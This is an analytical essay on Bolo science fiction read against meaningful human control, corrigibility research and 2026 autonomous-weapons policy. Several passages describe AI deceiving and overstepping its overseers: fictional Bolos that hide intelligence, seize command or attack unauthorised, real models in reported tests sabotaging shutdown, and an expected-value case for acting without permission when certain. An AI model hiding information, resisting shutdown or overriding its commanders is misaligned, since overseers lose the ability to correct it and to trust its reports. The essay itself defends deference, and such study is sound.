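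Denny is a Mark XX, so these rules would cover it if they applied to Laumer's stories. They don't fit his other machines very well. The narrator of "Combat Unit" spends 47 peaceful years on music and astronomy, and Bobby chats with its neighbours in a town square.

"Miles to Go" is about a Bolo that departs from the usual pattern. Captain Paul Merrit arrives at an overgrown depot on the planet Santa Cruz to take over a Mark XXIII, Unit NKE or Nike, whose first commander, Major Stavrakas, left it on standby before she died. Merrit expects it either to kill him on arrival or to wait passively until he activates it, but it does neither. His vehicle carries the transponder code of an officer who would now be 124 years old, and he has not sent the proper authorisation. Nike considers that he may be an intruder, but reasons that his small craft cannot endanger a Bolo and that deadly force would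 be wrong.

Nike keeps watching the man. His uniform is slightly off, but Nike's files are almost eighty years old, so it attributes the difference to changes over time. Once he is inside, it aims a rifle at his head, asks who he is and requests an update to its records. It accepts him as its commander only after reading the update and hearing the correct code word, "Leonidas".

The Bolo of "The Last Command" had spent nearly as long underground and never asked whether its information was out of date. Nike asks almost immediately, because Stavrakas, a research specialist, had altered its mind far beyond what the Brigade considered acceptable. An ordinary Mark XXIII with its safeguards intact would probably have killed Merrit if he had arrived without the right codes, and he had those only because part of an old dispatch had survived a raid. When Nike learns how far it exceeds newer models,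 it even worries that Merrit is doing nothing about its irregularity, whereas Caesar treats its superiors as the problem.

The one safeguard left in Nike is an override program that erases a Bolo's mind if it refuses an authorised order. When a traitorous officer gives Nike an order, it refuses and the program kills it. Like Banner's lock in "The Night of the Trolls", the program cannot take into account why an authorised man is giving an order. After Nike's death, later models have different conditions for triggering the program, but making it harder to trigger also makes it easier for a malfunctioning Bolo to refuse orders.

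Weber returned to the problem in other stories, collected in *Bolo!* (2005). In one, according to Baen Books' description, a Bolo with a damaged brain believes it is protecting two children from an enemy that doesn't exist, and another Bolo has to hunt it down and rescue the children. The damaged Bolo still has the values its makers wanted, but those values endanger the children because it will defend them against anyone who comes to help.

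In another story, a Bolo receives an order that amounts to genocide and must decide whether to disobey. Denny had no order to break, and Nike's order came from a traitor, but here the objection is to the order itself, so better checks on the officer's identity would not help. A program like the one that killed Nike would erase the Bolo for refusing, and the army could then give the same order to a more obedient machine.

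## Comparison with meaningful human control and corrigibility

Laumer, who died in 1993, did not use the terms "meaningful human control" or "corrigibility". Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the first into diplomacy in 2013, and AI researchers adopted the second in 2015. Readers have, however, connected his stories to autonomous weapons. In January 2008, a commenter on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* jokingly asked whether everyone was talking about Bolos.

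Brown made the comparison seriously in 2016. People still decided when a drone fired, but Brown expected that fighting over the radio spectrum would cut operators off from their machines and tempt armies to let the machines fire unsupervised. Brown did not welcome this, doubting that anyone would ever build a machine "as loyal and wise as a Bolo". Neither reader shows that Laumer influenced the people who design weapons or negotiate treaties.

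### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets out two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to be able to understand what the system can do, and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, so a self-directing weapon could meet both.

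The Mark III in "The Night of the Trolls" does badly on tracking because it let in a prisoner whom Mallon had sent, although Banner wanted to keep Mallon out. It does better on tracing because Banner knew exactly what he had programmed it to do.

Laumer's self-aware Bolos tend to have the opposite problem. Denny did what its leaders had sent it to do, for a reason its designers had given it. That arguably satisfies the tracking condition, although the officers may also have wanted their prototype back. The tracing condition is harder to satisfy, because Denny's advance surprised the officers in charge of it.

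Denny's defenders could reply that its designers could have foreseen this, because they knew they had built it to be brave. They could also argue that commanders answer for soldiers they cannot fully predict. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a Marine company commander, who cannot control each Marine after deploying them but still bears command responsibility for what they do. However, armies have long experience of trained soldiers and can put a soldier on trial. Denny's officers had no experience of self-aware Bolos, and their beliefs about this one were wrong.

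Caesar more clearly fails the tracing condition, because it hid its evidence of an invasion from the people who would have had to answer for its actions. Whether it meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. It ignored what officials wanted but served humanity's interest in surviving, which is arguably the more relevant reason.

In *Navigating the Minefield*, Colonel Ryan Bell (2025) lists practical requirements for meaningful human control: awareness of the situation, a system people can interpret, the ability to intervene, and clear accountability. When communications fail, Bell would permit only limited responses under strict conditions programmed in advance. When the narrator of "Combat Unit" cannot reach its Commander, it launches an offensive on its own judgement.

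### People who act like machines

Many proposals for human control require a person "in the loop" to approve each attack. Ryder (2020), in *EMSIAC Wars*, doubts that this achieves much. The paper is about Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), in which two computers called EMSIAC conduct the Third World War by sending soldiers orders on ticker tape. The survivors blame the computers, although people built them and chose to obey the tape. The hero, a surgeon named Martine, escapes by smashing the printer in his plane and flying away.

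In *Limbo* the machines take the blame for the humans. Ryder thinks modern drone warfare reverses this, with drone operators serving as "human alibis for the machines". Operators' training, orders and job all push them to agree with the computer, but the slim chance that they might refuse makes the strike look like a human decision.

This objection is strong against judging control by whether people are in the loop, but weaker against tracing, which requires understanding as well as presence. Jackson, chained by the ankle at the Mark III's Cancel key, is also in the loop but controls very little.

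Even a person who understands the situation and decides freely can get it wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

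Ramos thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. The incident shows how tracing helps after a mistake, since everyone knew who had decided and could ask him why. It does not show that people identify targets better than machines do.

### The rules in late 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026, more than 70 states had accepted that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

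A conference in Geneva went less far. On 18 November, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Three days later, the treaty's 128 members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia are reluctant to be bound, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a binding treaty, called the result "watered-down".

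The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. It uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of meaningful human control, and does not ban autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask its operator before continuing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. A weapon that changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and three before use. The deputy secretary may waive this review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

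On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks to American and allied forces if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

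Laumer's Bolos would have difficulty meeting the 2023 rules, which, according to Gallego's letter, require weapons to work as expected, stay within a geographical area and allow for termination. Denny did not behave as expected. The machine under New Devon left its burial site for a city, and nobody could switch it off until its old commander reached it.

### Maker or user

The American debate also concerns whether a weapon's maker or its user controls it. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

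One of these was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government was retaliating against it for its speech.

The government's worry resembles the capture problem in Laumer's stories, except that the outsider with access is the maker. Anthropic worries that the user might give a model a job its maker thinks it is unfit for. The tracing condition requires a responsible person somewhere in the chain of design and use, but it doesn't determine whether the maker or the user should prevail when they disagree.

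The two sides may not mean the same thing by "autonomous weapon." In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

### Corrigibility

Meaningful human control concerns the whole arrangement of people and machines, while corrigibility concerns only the machine's own disposition. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and three co-authors, defines the term by four criteria, and for each one, some Bolos meet it and others do not. Nike, in the table, is the altered Bolo in David Weber's "Miles to Go".

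| A corrigible system should | A Bolo that does | A Bolo that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to correct it or turn it off | Bobby accepts permanent deactivation | Caesar takes over the war from its commanders |
| Not deceive or manipulate its overseers | Denny answers the project manager openly | Caesar hides the coming invasion |
| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | Nike worries that its commander is ignoring its irregularity | The narrator of "Combat Unit" notices that its standby order is missing and tells nobody |
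| Preserve its overseers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself | The same narrator calls for help and regains contact with Command | Caesar pushes for its own completion without explaining why |

The criteria for corrigibility require a system to accept correction only from its legitimate overseers, so the narrator of "Combat Unit" does not violate them by resisting the enemy technician. But it later accepts a new commander because of a recorded code. If the enemy had had the recording, a perfectly corrigible Bolo would have let the enemy correct it.

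Soares and his co-authors also explain why corrigibility is hard to build. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. The narrator of "Combat Unit" reasons in much the same way when it links its fear of oblivion to its function.

Suppose engineers give the machine a shutdown button and a score for each outcome. The machine then has a reason to keep people away from the button if carrying on scores higher, or to press the button itself if shutting down does. The engineers could adjust the scores so that the machine is indifferent between the two, but then it has no reason to keep the button working. None of the proposals in the paper met all the criteria.

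Resistance to shutdown was once only a theoretical problem, but in tests during 2025 and 2026, Palisade Research and others found that some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The models sometimes did this even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

### Refusing an order and resisting correction

A corrigible machine does not have to obey every order. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Under it, Claude may object to an instruction and may decline to take part in something it judges seriously wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or try to escape or prevent its own shutdown or retraining.

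By this standard, a Bolo may refuse an order to commit genocide as long as it refuses openly and then lets its commanders switch it off. Nike's refusal of a traitor's order is also compatible with corrigibility. Caesar's case is different because Caesar conceals what it knows and takes decisions away from the people in charge.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, uses a simple model to study when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

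Suppose a Bolo is considering an attack. The target has a 60 per cent chance of being an enemy fortress, which would make the attack worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance of being a friendly city, which would make it worth −20. Attacking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, while switching off is worth 0.

A perfect overseer would allow every good attack and stop every bad one, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. A more realistic overseer, who errs a fifth of the time, would allow only 80 per cent of the good attacks, which adds 4.8, and 20 per cent of the bad ones, which subtracts 1.6. Deferring is then worth 3.2, which is still much better than attacking at once.

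| The Bolo's belief | Attack at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to one who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of a fortress | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Certain of a fortress | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

A Bolo that is certain the attack is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and only 8 from deferring to the overseer, who would wrongly stop it one time in five. With these numbers, the Bolo prefers to act without permission once it is more than about 89 per cent sure of that value.

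Caesar reasons this way because it is sure of the invasion and has a low opinion of the generals, so asking them seems only to risk being stopped. The calculation is safe only if the certainty is justified. If a Bolo feels certain when the real odds are 60 to 40, it expects 10 from attacking but will average −2, compared with 3.2 from deferring.

### Good values that nobody can check

A case can still be made for a machine that may override bad orders. People in authority sometimes order atrocities, and a Bolo that refuses but then accepts erasure may not prevent them. The officials overseeing Caesar were fools, and obeying them might have lost humanity the war. If a machine had better values and better judgement than its overseers, forcing it to defer would sometimes produce a worse result.

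The reply is that overseers cannot yet verify that a machine has such values. Permission to override orders for good reasons would in practice cover every machine that believed its reasons were good, including Weber's damaged Bolo, which is sure it is protecting two children. Anthropic accepts in its constitution that Claude might be right that escaping human control would do good, and might even know it was right. But people don't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude on the evidence they do have. Anthropic expects to allow Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

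This reply is convincing for now, but deferring can lead to worse decisions. In the example, a machine that is right loses 2 points on average by consulting an overseer who is wrong one time in five, and in an alien invasion a single wrong answer could be fatal. A machine can reduce this loss without taking control by giving its overseer better information. If Caesar's evidence had cut the generals' error rate from one in five to one in twenty, deferring to them would have been worth 9.5 points on average instead of 8.
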